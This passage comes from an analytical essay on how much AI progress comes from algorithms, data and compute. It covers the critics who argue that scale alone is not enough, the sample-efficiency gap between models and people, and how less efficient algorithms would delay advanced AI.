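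Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenisers or many small inventions could explain the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, but the ranges around both numbers are wide enough that there may be no gap. The ranking is a stronger result, because the change of architecture and the 2022 correction together still provide most of the total when the exponents vary by 25%.

### Progress compared with what?

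The transformer's advantage seems to grow with compute, so its measured progress depends on the older algorithm you compare it with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, the transformer's efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't improve compared with a standard transformer.

Ho and colleagues' estimate combines gains from new inventions with gains from older ones that help more as models grow. The models in their dataset got larger and newer at the same time, and the formula counts any improvement not explained by size as progress over time. Part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas could be developers getting more out of the transformer, which dates from 2017.

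*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the difference with two simple models. In the usual one, capability equals the quality of the algorithms times the compute, so better algorithms always help. In the alternative, an algorithmic improvement helps only if there is enough compute to use it, and once compute stops growing, capability eventually stops growing too. According to the appendix, Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. That seems too strong, because their result is extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters.

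The historical data don't settle the question either. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these fit the data nearly as well as their preferred version. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covered too few models across different amounts of compute to test it. The controlled experiments are small, but they are the best evidence that much of the measured progress depends on scale.

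### Mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts models, a recent change, may also be among the improvements that grow with compute. Some of their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so a mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters for the same amount of computation, which gives it more room to store knowledge.

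Gundlach and colleagues couldn't easily train mixture-of-experts models at small scale, so they took a fixed twofold efficiency gain from earlier papers. Forethought argues that this figure is too low and that the gain isn't fixed. Its main evidence is *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models. The researchers used the smaller models to fit a law for how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves, then used that law to design a 17.5-billion-parameter model. As predicted, it was more than seven times as efficient as its dense equivalent.

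Forethought puts that result at about 10^22 FLOP and cites another paper that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The two papers give different sizes for the gain, but in both it keeps growing with compute.

Replacing a gain of 2 with one of 7 would raise the total from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold if the gains multiplied fully, but the other experiments suggest they wouldn't. These figures also count only arithmetic. *Towards Greater Leverage* leaves memory use and traffic between chips to future work, and both can make a large mixture more expensive to train than its operation count implies.

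### Old recipes with new data

None of these experiments varied the data. Patel and Han varied it in September 2026 by crossing recipes for building a model with collections of text. They chose one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb starts from crawls of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to choose the text that should improve a model most.

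They trained the combinations with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different corpora, so they scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12.0 times more compute, and the improvement in recipes was worth 3.7 times more.

The gains from better data and a better recipe overlap. Patel and Han found that changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold. Data contribute more whichever change is made first. If the data are improved first, the better recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25, but if the recipe is improved first, the better data still add a factor of about 4.

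However, Patel and Han's experiment leaves out both of the changes that dominate Gundlach and colleagues' total. Their comparison starts in 2019, when the standard recipe was already a transformer. They also looked for the best division between network size and text at every compute budget, so even the GPT-2 recipe benefited from the 2022 correction. Their result therefore doesn't show that data have mattered more than architecture since 2017.

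| Source of progress | Ho and colleagues | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | Included | 352× | Left out |
| Division of compute between size and data | Included | 3.7× | Left out |
| Smaller changes to the model | Included | 2.6×, with mixtures of experts | 3.7×, without them |
| Better data | Included, but not separately | Left out of the total | 12.0× |
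| Compute | Up to the largest models of 2023 | 1.3×10^22 FLOP, extrapolated | 10^19 FLOP, measured |

The two experiments roughly agree on the smaller changes. A 2025 transformer recipe is a few times better than one from 2017 or 2019, which is modest progress for so much research.

The 12-fold gain from data is harder to generalise. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText in Patel and Han's tests, probably because the questions are in ordinary English prose. A programming test could have ranked the corpora very differently.

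Better data could contribute less to progress as training runs grow. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. Developers also can't keep improving a fixed collection of web text forever.

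Patel and Han's most important caveat is that the newer recipes probably contributed more by making larger training runs possible than by saving compute. As networks grow and runs get longer, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long to finish. Mixtures of experts, faster attention software, and changes to normalisation and initialisation all reduce these problems. The experiment doesn't measure this benefit, because even its largest run used only a quarter as much compute as *nanochat*. If a recipe from 2019 fails at 10^25 FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain measured at 10^19 FLOP is a very poor guide to the newer recipe's value.

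### Millidge's and Byrnes's accounts

Millidge had argued before this experiment, from his experience in the field, that data was important. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 Alibaba model that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, even though the two have practically the same architecture and training setup. Companies that sell labelled data and expert-written examples to AI laboratories each earn around $1 billion a year, which suggests that the laboratories think better data is worth paying for.

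He also proposed a test much like Patel and Han's, with old and new architectures trained on old and new data. He predicted that most of the gains would come from the data, and at a small scale he was right. His comparison of Qwen3 and Llama 2 is weaker evidence because, by his own account, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better. He also thinks that developers increasingly choose data to match the benchmarks. If so, part of the measured progress may be better preparation for those tests.

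Uncounted compute also inflates some of the gains from data. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency if you leave out the compute used to train BERT.

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about algorithms by a different method. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts longer context windows separately because he doesn't know how to quantify them. He also counts faster software for particular chips separately, and its gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

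To check his account, Byrnes broke down the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on that model in 2019. When Byrnes was writing, *nanochat* could match it for $73, about 1/600 as much.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software tuned to the chips | 2.5 |
| Total | 600 |

Only the total was measured. Byrnes guessed at a plausible way to divide it, and he says he has never trained a language model. But Patel and Han's later experiment gives figures of the same order, although its gain from data is about three times the gain from algorithms, compared with 1.6 times in Byrnes's division.

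Amodei gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that such improvements cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. Byrnes reads this as a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years and suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them cut the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the 60%. The company could call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more chips running at the same efficiency as before. However, Amodei has seen years of unpublished work at a leading laboratory, and some of his total could come from better data.

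Millidge and Byrnes agree that the core algorithm has changed little since the transformer, but they explain the estimates of rapid progress differently. Millidge mostly credits data. Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' estimate mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage over older networks, and he expects better data to improve benchmark results and practical usefulness more than the loss. Both could be right, since Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, while Millidge is talking about tests of knowledge, mathematics and code.

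Epoch AI thinks that past progress came both from better data and from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. It points out that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but a fixed algorithm can't if its advantage grows only with scale.

Reinforcement learning, a newer way of training models, has provided many of the gains of the past two years, but none of these breakdowns includes it. The first reasoning models used it to learn to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI lists one estimate that this improved their results on science and mathematics tests as much as about ten times more compute would have. These models also need good data and a base model that already succeeds some of the time, so this gain is also hard to credit to the algorithm alone.

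## Is there something that scale cannot supply without a new algorithm?

All these measurements of progress concern methods that people have already found. Several prominent researchers think these methods share a defect that more data and compute won't fix. This is a stronger claim than saying that a better algorithm would save compute. It contradicts the sufficiency claim, at least for language models, because it implies that they will plateau before they become advanced AI.

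### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks AI needs a world model. This is a system that learns from cameras and other sensors to predict what will happen next, including the consequences of its own actions, so that it can choose between plans. Observer reported in June 2026 that he thinks better language models could lead to human-level AI, but only slowly.

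LeCun's proposed design is called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that JEPA compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, instead of predicting every pixel or word. A driver, for example, needs to predict where the car in front will go, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. A robot running Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before when told to. This shows that the design can work on short tasks, but it doesn't show that language models will fail at longer ones.

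Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think current AI lacks continual learning. Developers stop training a language model before they release it, so nothing it encounters afterwards changes its parameters. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Their "big world hypothesis", as summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is that an agent must keep updating its approximations because the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it trains on new ones. Sutton and Javed think ideas from their own algorithm, continual backprop, can solve this. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

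Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, thinks the main problem is generalisation, meaning how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that 2012–2020 was an age of research, 2020–2025 was an age of scaling, and research was the priority again. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

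Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He says he has ideas about the learning principle behind this difference but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that the human brain proves it exists. Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* that Byrnes expects language models to plateau and a brain-like form of actor-critic reinforcement learning to overtake them. In actor-critic methods, one part chooses actions while another learns to predict how well things will turn out.

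These proposals would change different parts of the learning algorithm. LeCun would mainly change what the network predicts, while Sutton and Javed would remove the boundary between training and use. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* adds another candidate, training signals. It argues that researchers have barely explored them, despite largely mastering architectures and learning rules, and that evolution may have given different parts of the brain their own specialised signals. The critics agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

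Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also expects a major discovery. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, quotes him as betting that researchers can find another architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus treats this as an admission that scaling won't be enough. But in the quotation, Altman predicts only that a better architecture exists. Someone could believe that and still think transformers would reach advanced AI, just more slowly. The size of the predicted gain is also vague, since estimates of the transformer's gain range from about 7-fold to 352-fold.

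### Who has money in each answer?

People on both sides have a financial interest in being right.

| Person | Organisation | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AMI Labs, which builds world models | Raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion |
| Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence | Raised $3 billion |
| Sutton and Javed | Oak Lab | Their new company depends on continual learning |
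| Amodei | Anthropic | Revenue from language models, about $9–10 billion in 2025 |
| Altman | OpenAI | Revenue from language models, although he also expects a new architecture |

Some investors and companies have backed both language models and world models. Nvidia, which sells chips for training language models, also invested in AMI Labs, and Google DeepMind announced plans for large world models in early 2025.

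Research on the alternatives has much less money. Patel told Sutskever that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5–6 billion a year, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large companies split their resources among many products and projects, and that testing a new idea doesn't require the biggest computer. But he agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute.

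These investments make the discovery claim more plausible, because well-funded teams are now looking outside the mainstream, but we can't tell from the investments whether there is anything to find.

### How much more data do models need than people?

The critics' best evidence is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, June 2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion and 500,000 times as much at 100 trillion, which Patel rounds up to nearly a million.

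Other skills show similar gaps. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles and still sometimes make strange mistakes. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of games against itself.

Many of these comparisons are unfair, as *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues. The teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, whereas the network starts with random numbers. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise ladders or enemies. Players then took over 20 minutes to finish the game instead of under 2, so most of their apparent talent for learning it was prior knowledge.

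Byrnes answered in the comments that the gap remains even in a fair comparison. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argued that companies would have done this if they could, because it would be far easier than what they do now. The essay's author disagreed that it would be easier, partly because the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it holds nothing else.

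Evolution is the most common explanation for the gap. Amodei told Patel that pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and learning during a lifetime, because language models, unlike brains, start as blank slates. Patel objects that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored that much learned knowledge in the genome, but it could have stored a good learning algorithm, including the right training signals. If so, the gap would come from a better algorithm, which supports the critics. Sutskever adds that people learn mathematics and programming well, although both appeared very late in our evolutionary history.

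Human senses also supply much more data than language does. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it could match or exceed the training data of the leading models. But Byrnes estimates that over 99% of this data is visual, and people blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as everyone else, so the extra data can't explain very much.

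Some algorithms already learn from little real experience. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, builds a model of a video game and uses it to plan ahead. After about two hours of play per game, its median score on a set of Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly on some games with rare rewards. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a simulation of the game that it had built from 2,500 hours of recorded play.

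These systems replace real data with computation. Byrnes objects that imagined games should count when we compare algorithms with people. That is reasonable if we want to understand the brain, but it matters for forecasting that developers can use spare compute to generate imagined games when real data are scarce. So far the method works in fairly narrow environments. Nobody has demonstrated a world model broad enough to train a general system on most kinds of work.

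### What happens when the data stop growing?

The longer form of the scaling law shows why a shortage of data makes the algorithm more important:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. However large the network becomes, B/D^b stays the same. The constants published in the Chinchilla study are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. With a trillion tokens of text, they give these values:

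| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 0.162 | 0.179 | 0.341 |
| 100 billion | 6×10^23 | 0.074 | 0.179 | 0.253 |
| 1 trillion | 6×10^24 | 0.034 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| 10 trillion | 6×10^25 | 0.015 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.179 | 0.179 |

The thousandfold increase in compute from the first row to the fourth removes 43% of the reducible loss. If the developer could instead multiply parameters and text by about 32 each, the same compute would remove 65%.

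Suppose a new algorithm learns as much from one token as the old one does from five. With unlimited text, it needs a fifth of the compute at every scale, so it is a scale-invariant improvement, worth about a year of compute growth. But if there are only a trillion tokens, the new algorithm reaches a reducible loss of 0.179 with about 150 billion parameters. The old one would need an infinitely large network to reach the same loss, and no amount of compute would take it lower.

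We can also use the formula to test the idea that people need less data because their brains are bigger. In a run that divides its compute optimally, the size term is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term. If the size term were removed, the developer could reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel makes the same argument and gives a factor of about ten. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates the brain's synapse count at about 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest current models. Enlarging an optimally trained model 15-fold would cut its data needs only about fourfold, far less than 50,000-fold.

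Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. The calculation supports him if a synapse is roughly comparable to a parameter and the formula holds for networks much larger than those in the Chinchilla study. It also applies to a network trained from scratch, using each text once. Developers can train a network on the same text several times, but a large network may then overfit, meaning that it starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere.

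### Experiments with scarce text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied how to train a model on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. That is Patel's estimate of how much language a person encounters by adulthood. The researchers repeated the text, enlarged the networks and tuned regularisation (penalties or random noise that discourage memorising). They also used ensembling, which means training several networks independently and averaging their predictions.

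The whole combination would need an estimated 5.17 times less data than the baseline, based on extrapolating the results to unlimited compute. A single network eight times smaller than the ensemble, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from ensembling. In a separate test that continued a model's training on mathematical text, the methods improved data efficiency 17.5-fold.

Fairly simple changes to the training recipe can partly replace missing data. But a fivefold improvement would still leave a roughly 10,000-fold gap between models and people. The researchers predict that the improvement will persist with more text, which is worth checking because 200 million tokens is tiny by current standards.

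A different training objective can also help. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model hides random tokens throughout a text and learns to restore them. The hidden tokens change with each pass through the text, so repeated text stays useful for longer.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that autoregressive models do better at first but overfit after many passes through the same data. Diffusion models keep improving and overtake them once compute exceeds a threshold, which the paper gives a formula for. Diffusion is therefore another scale-dependent improvement, although the gain depends on the amount of compute per token of available text.

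However, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that most of the benefit comes from randomly hiding tokens, so the diffusion objective itself may not be what matters. Autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, matched or beat diffusion models. Dropout and weight decay are both old techniques, and a shortage of text could bring dropout back into use. This supports the view that the algorithms are interchangeable, since once researchers understood the advantage of one method, they could give it to the other.

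Developers can also make new text from old. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2025 experiment, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, in which researchers found pairs of related documents, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to produce extra training text. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more original text would have given. The method required extra compute but did not use a stronger model as a teacher.

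In a 2026 experiment described in the same essay, a network began training without language, by predicting patterns on a grid that followed hidden rules. After about 160 million tokens of this, it learned ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. It even did better than a network whose first 1.6 billion tokens were web text, perhaps because it learned from the patterns how to work out rules from context.

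### Can developers do without human-level learning?

Amodei accepts that the difference in sample efficiency is a puzzle but guesses that it probably doesn't matter, because a model needs to learn a wide range of skills only once and can then adapt using its context, the text it is given. He compares this with the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of literary texts and generalised badly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad selection of web pages and started to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same pattern as the tasks become more varied.

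Patel asked why laboratories would then need to build so many tasks that teach models to use particular programs. He had also tried using language models for work like choosing clips from an interview. They did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he couldn't help them improve over months, as he can with an employee. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain about this, because a coding agent can read the whole codebase. Patel answered that code is unusual, since most jobs have no such complete record of what a worker needs to know.

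A long enough context might replace some continual learning. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, only about twice what the longest contexts Amodei describes can hold. But this estimate leaves out what the worker sees, and models reportedly get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei thinks this is an engineering problem. He also told Patel in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though existing methods might be enough without it.

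Patel thinks AI can be useful despite its poor sample efficiency. It would be a waste of money to train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train one model this way and spread the cost over billions of uses. Poor sample efficiency is a problem for unusual work, because nobody can collect enough examples in advance. Patel reports that teaching a model a skill now takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and marking schemes.

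Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that AI could get around the problem by first automating AI research. The automated researchers would then find an algorithm that learns at least as efficiently as people do. With such an algorithm, gathering enough data for an ordinary job could be quick, because 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience.

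A new algorithm would also have to work outside the data centre where AI developed it. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero could learn both chess and Go, although a network that has learned chess can't play Go.

Forethought expects delays. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such writing and code to learn from, and models that need many examples may struggle to use it. Data will also get harder to improve once AI is better than the human experts who supply it. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, its term for AI rapidly improving AI.

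Forethought is replying to the critics but accepts much of what they say. It expects AI to learn most real jobs with a new algorithm, so its argument supports the discovery claim rather than interchangeability. The argument also depends on today's methods being good enough to automate AI research, and Forethought says a shortage of data might significantly delay that automation. There is plenty of code to learn from, but much less data showing good judgement about which experiments to run.

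### Was reasoning training a new algorithm?

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a program can mark the model's answers, is a useful test of these arguments because both sides cite it as evidence for their view.

Amodei sees this as the same kind of scaling as before. Reinforcement learning was already on his 2017 list of objectives that can scale, and he told Patel that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of training time on a wide variety of tasks, not only maths contests. Patel calls reinforcement learning a kind of synthetic data generation, because compute and a checker produce correct solutions for the model to imitate. Sutskever describes a change from one type of scaling to another. He also says that a value function, which estimates partway through a task whether it is going well, could let a model learn sooner than a single score at the end does. But he thinks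 anything possible with a value function is also possible without one, only more slowly.

This was a new algorithm under the definition used here, since the objective and the training recipe changed even though the architecture didn't. The tenfold gain that Epoch AI lists for it is equivalent to roughly 20 months of growth in training compute. That is much less than the gain Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the transformer, but more than any single small change to the transformer achieved in their tests.

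*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) anticipated the role of reinforcement learning through a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer argued that reinforcement learning would become practical once a model could solve a problem once in a hundred attempts. The sceptic answered that nobody had shown it could add to a model's underlying abilities. The sceptic also thought that, without reinforcement learning or synthetic data, fixing the data shortage would take a much bigger jump in sample efficiency than the one from LSTMs to transformers.

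The believer was largely right about the method, which worked once base models were good enough, as you'd expect if compute and data determine when an algorithm becomes useful. But the sceptic was also right that continuing with pretraining alone would have been a worse plan. It is still unclear whether scale can supply sample efficiency without a new algorithm. In GRPO, a common version of the method, a model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

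If the remaining ingredients are like this one, developers can add them to existing models fairly quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how far back in the history of AI a new paradigm would branch off from language models. It expects advanced AI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning. A system that also used the transformer would be similar to today's chatbots, and most of the existing chips, data and expertise would still be useful. Byrnes expects advanced AI to differ from today's chatbots much more than that.

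### What the 2026 results add

Sceptics have to explain why language models have improved so quickly on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of new game-like environments by itself, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context.

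The September scores are evidence that language models can learn unfamiliar tasks, despite the March score. Both September tests used the same model, and better handling of what it had already seen raised its score by 37 percentage points without any change to its training. This favours Amodei's view that context can partly substitute for continual learning.

But the scores don't measure how much data the model needed before the test. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could learn a new one quickly and still have needed far more experience than a person to get that good. Sutskever also suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning tasks with well-known benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than usefulness at real work.

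## How far would a different algorithm move the date of advanced AI?

If today's methods lack nothing essential, a worse algorithm would delay advanced AI, not prevent it. The delay depends on the algorithm's handicap (how many times more compute it needs) and on how fast compute grows. A simple formula estimates the delay from these two quantities. It is fairly reliable for small handicaps, but several of its assumptions fail for large ones.

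### Converting a handicap into years

Suppose a method needs f times as much compute as its rival, and the compute in the largest training runs grows g times a year. After T years, compute has grown by a factor of g^T. The worse method reaches its rival's present level when g^T = f, so the delay is

T = ln f / ln g

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite, an algorithm that needs twice as much compute would delay advanced AI by about six months, and one that needs ten times as much would delay it by about 1.6 years. The 352-fold advantage they extrapolated for the transformer over the LSTM is equivalent to 4.2 years of compute growth.

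The change in date depends on the logarithm of f, so large disagreements about f become much smaller disagreements about dates. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer's gain was 7.2-fold, about a fiftieth of the 352-fold estimate, but the two estimates move the date by 1.4 and 4.2 years.

A better algorithm brings the date forward by the same amount, but no earlier than the present. If transformers were on course to reach advanced AI in three years, an algorithm 352 times as efficient could reach it with the hardware people already own, as soon as someone found the algorithm and trained a model with it.

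The formula assumes that only compute improves, but researchers limited to LSTMs would still have collected better text and improved their training recipes. Patel and Han measured the combined gain from these changes for transformers as a factor of 1.57 a year. If LSTMs had gained at the same rate, the 4.2-year delay would shrink to 3.1 years.

### When the handicap grows with scale

The effect on the date is easier to estimate when an algorithm's handicap is fixed. For the LSTM, the measurements suggest that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, roughly as f(C) = k·C^c, where C is the compute the LSTM uses and c is below 1.

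Suppose somebody trains a transformer with compute C_T, and an LSTM needs C_L to match it. By the definition of the compute-equivalent gain, C_T = C_L / f(C_L), which equals C_L^(1−c) / k. Solving for C_L gives

C_L = (k·C_T)^(1/(1−c))

and the delay is ln(C_L / C_T) / ln g. In the earlier example with invented numbers, method Q had k = 1 and c = 1/2, so the old method needed the square of Q's compute: 10,000 units to match 100.

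The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the LSTM and the modern transformer imply a k of about 0.00024 and a c of about 0.28. If both curves continue, the delay gets longer for more ambitious targets:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Handicap | Delay at 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 9×10^19 | 91 | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 | 5×10^22 | 540 | 4.5 years |
| 10^22 | 3×10^25 | 3,200 | 5.7 years |
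| 10^24 | 2×10^28 | 19,000 | 7.0 years |
| 10^26 | 1×10^31 | 120,000 | 8.3 years |

The handicap at 10^22 FLOP is much larger than 352-fold, partly because that figure is for a 2017 transformer that divides its compute badly between network size and text. Rounding in the published exponents can also change the result by a factor of two, or six months.

The bottom row extrapolates about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments. Making the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, as before, gives a delay of 6 to 11 years in that row. The table also assumes that nobody would have improved the LSTM's design in all that time, though the developers of the xLSTM later did.

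The delay depends heavily on c. At c = 0.28, the older method's compute has to rise as about the 1.4th power of the transformer's, and at c = 0.9 as the tenth power. At c = 1, the older method stops improving, and that plateau would refute the sufficiency claim.

### If compute grows more slowly

All these delays are based on compute continuing to grow 4.1-fold a year. The table shows how the delay from a fixed handicap changes if compute grows at a different rate. The last column uses Barnett's estimate of compute growth from better hardware alone, with no growth in budgets.

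| Handicap | 4.1× a year | 2× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 3.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 352 | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 22 years |

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much a plausible slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. They measured progress by the time horizon, a statistic from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. In their model, AI that can do month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. If the AI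 has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

If compute growth slows, delays are longer for harder targets because more of the progress has to happen in the slow years. A less efficient algorithm has the same effect, since it needs more compute to reach any target. For example, suppose compute grows 4.1-fold a year for three years and 1.5-fold a year after that. If a transformer would reach some target after two years, a method that needs 10 times as much compute would take one more fast year and then 2.2 slow ones. The delay would be 3.2 years, about twice what it would be if compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year.

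In this model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute limits those experiments while researchers' labour doesn't. So if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. They tested the link between compute and ability by comparing small and large models within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the link but doesn't test the assumption about labour. Under that assumption, AI researchers couldn't speed up progress without more chips.

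The years are already out of date because Whitfill and colleagues started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Faster growth brings every milestone closer, and more of them could arrive before a slowdown begins.

### If the text or the money isn't there

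Extra compute helps only if there is enough data to train on. The standard advice is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a transformer trained with 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 18 trillion tokens. If the same ratio suits LSTMs, the LSTM in the bottom row of the earlier table needs about 340 times as much text, or 6,000 trillion tokens, far more than the leading models train on. Developers could repeat text or generate more, but both methods have limits. An LSTM that ran out of text would fall further behind the transformer than the formula predicts.

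A bigger problem in estimating what would have happened without the transformer is that weaker models would have attracted less money. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best models currently gain about 15 points a year. If that relationship holds, a company whose models were a year less advanced would earn a tenth as much.

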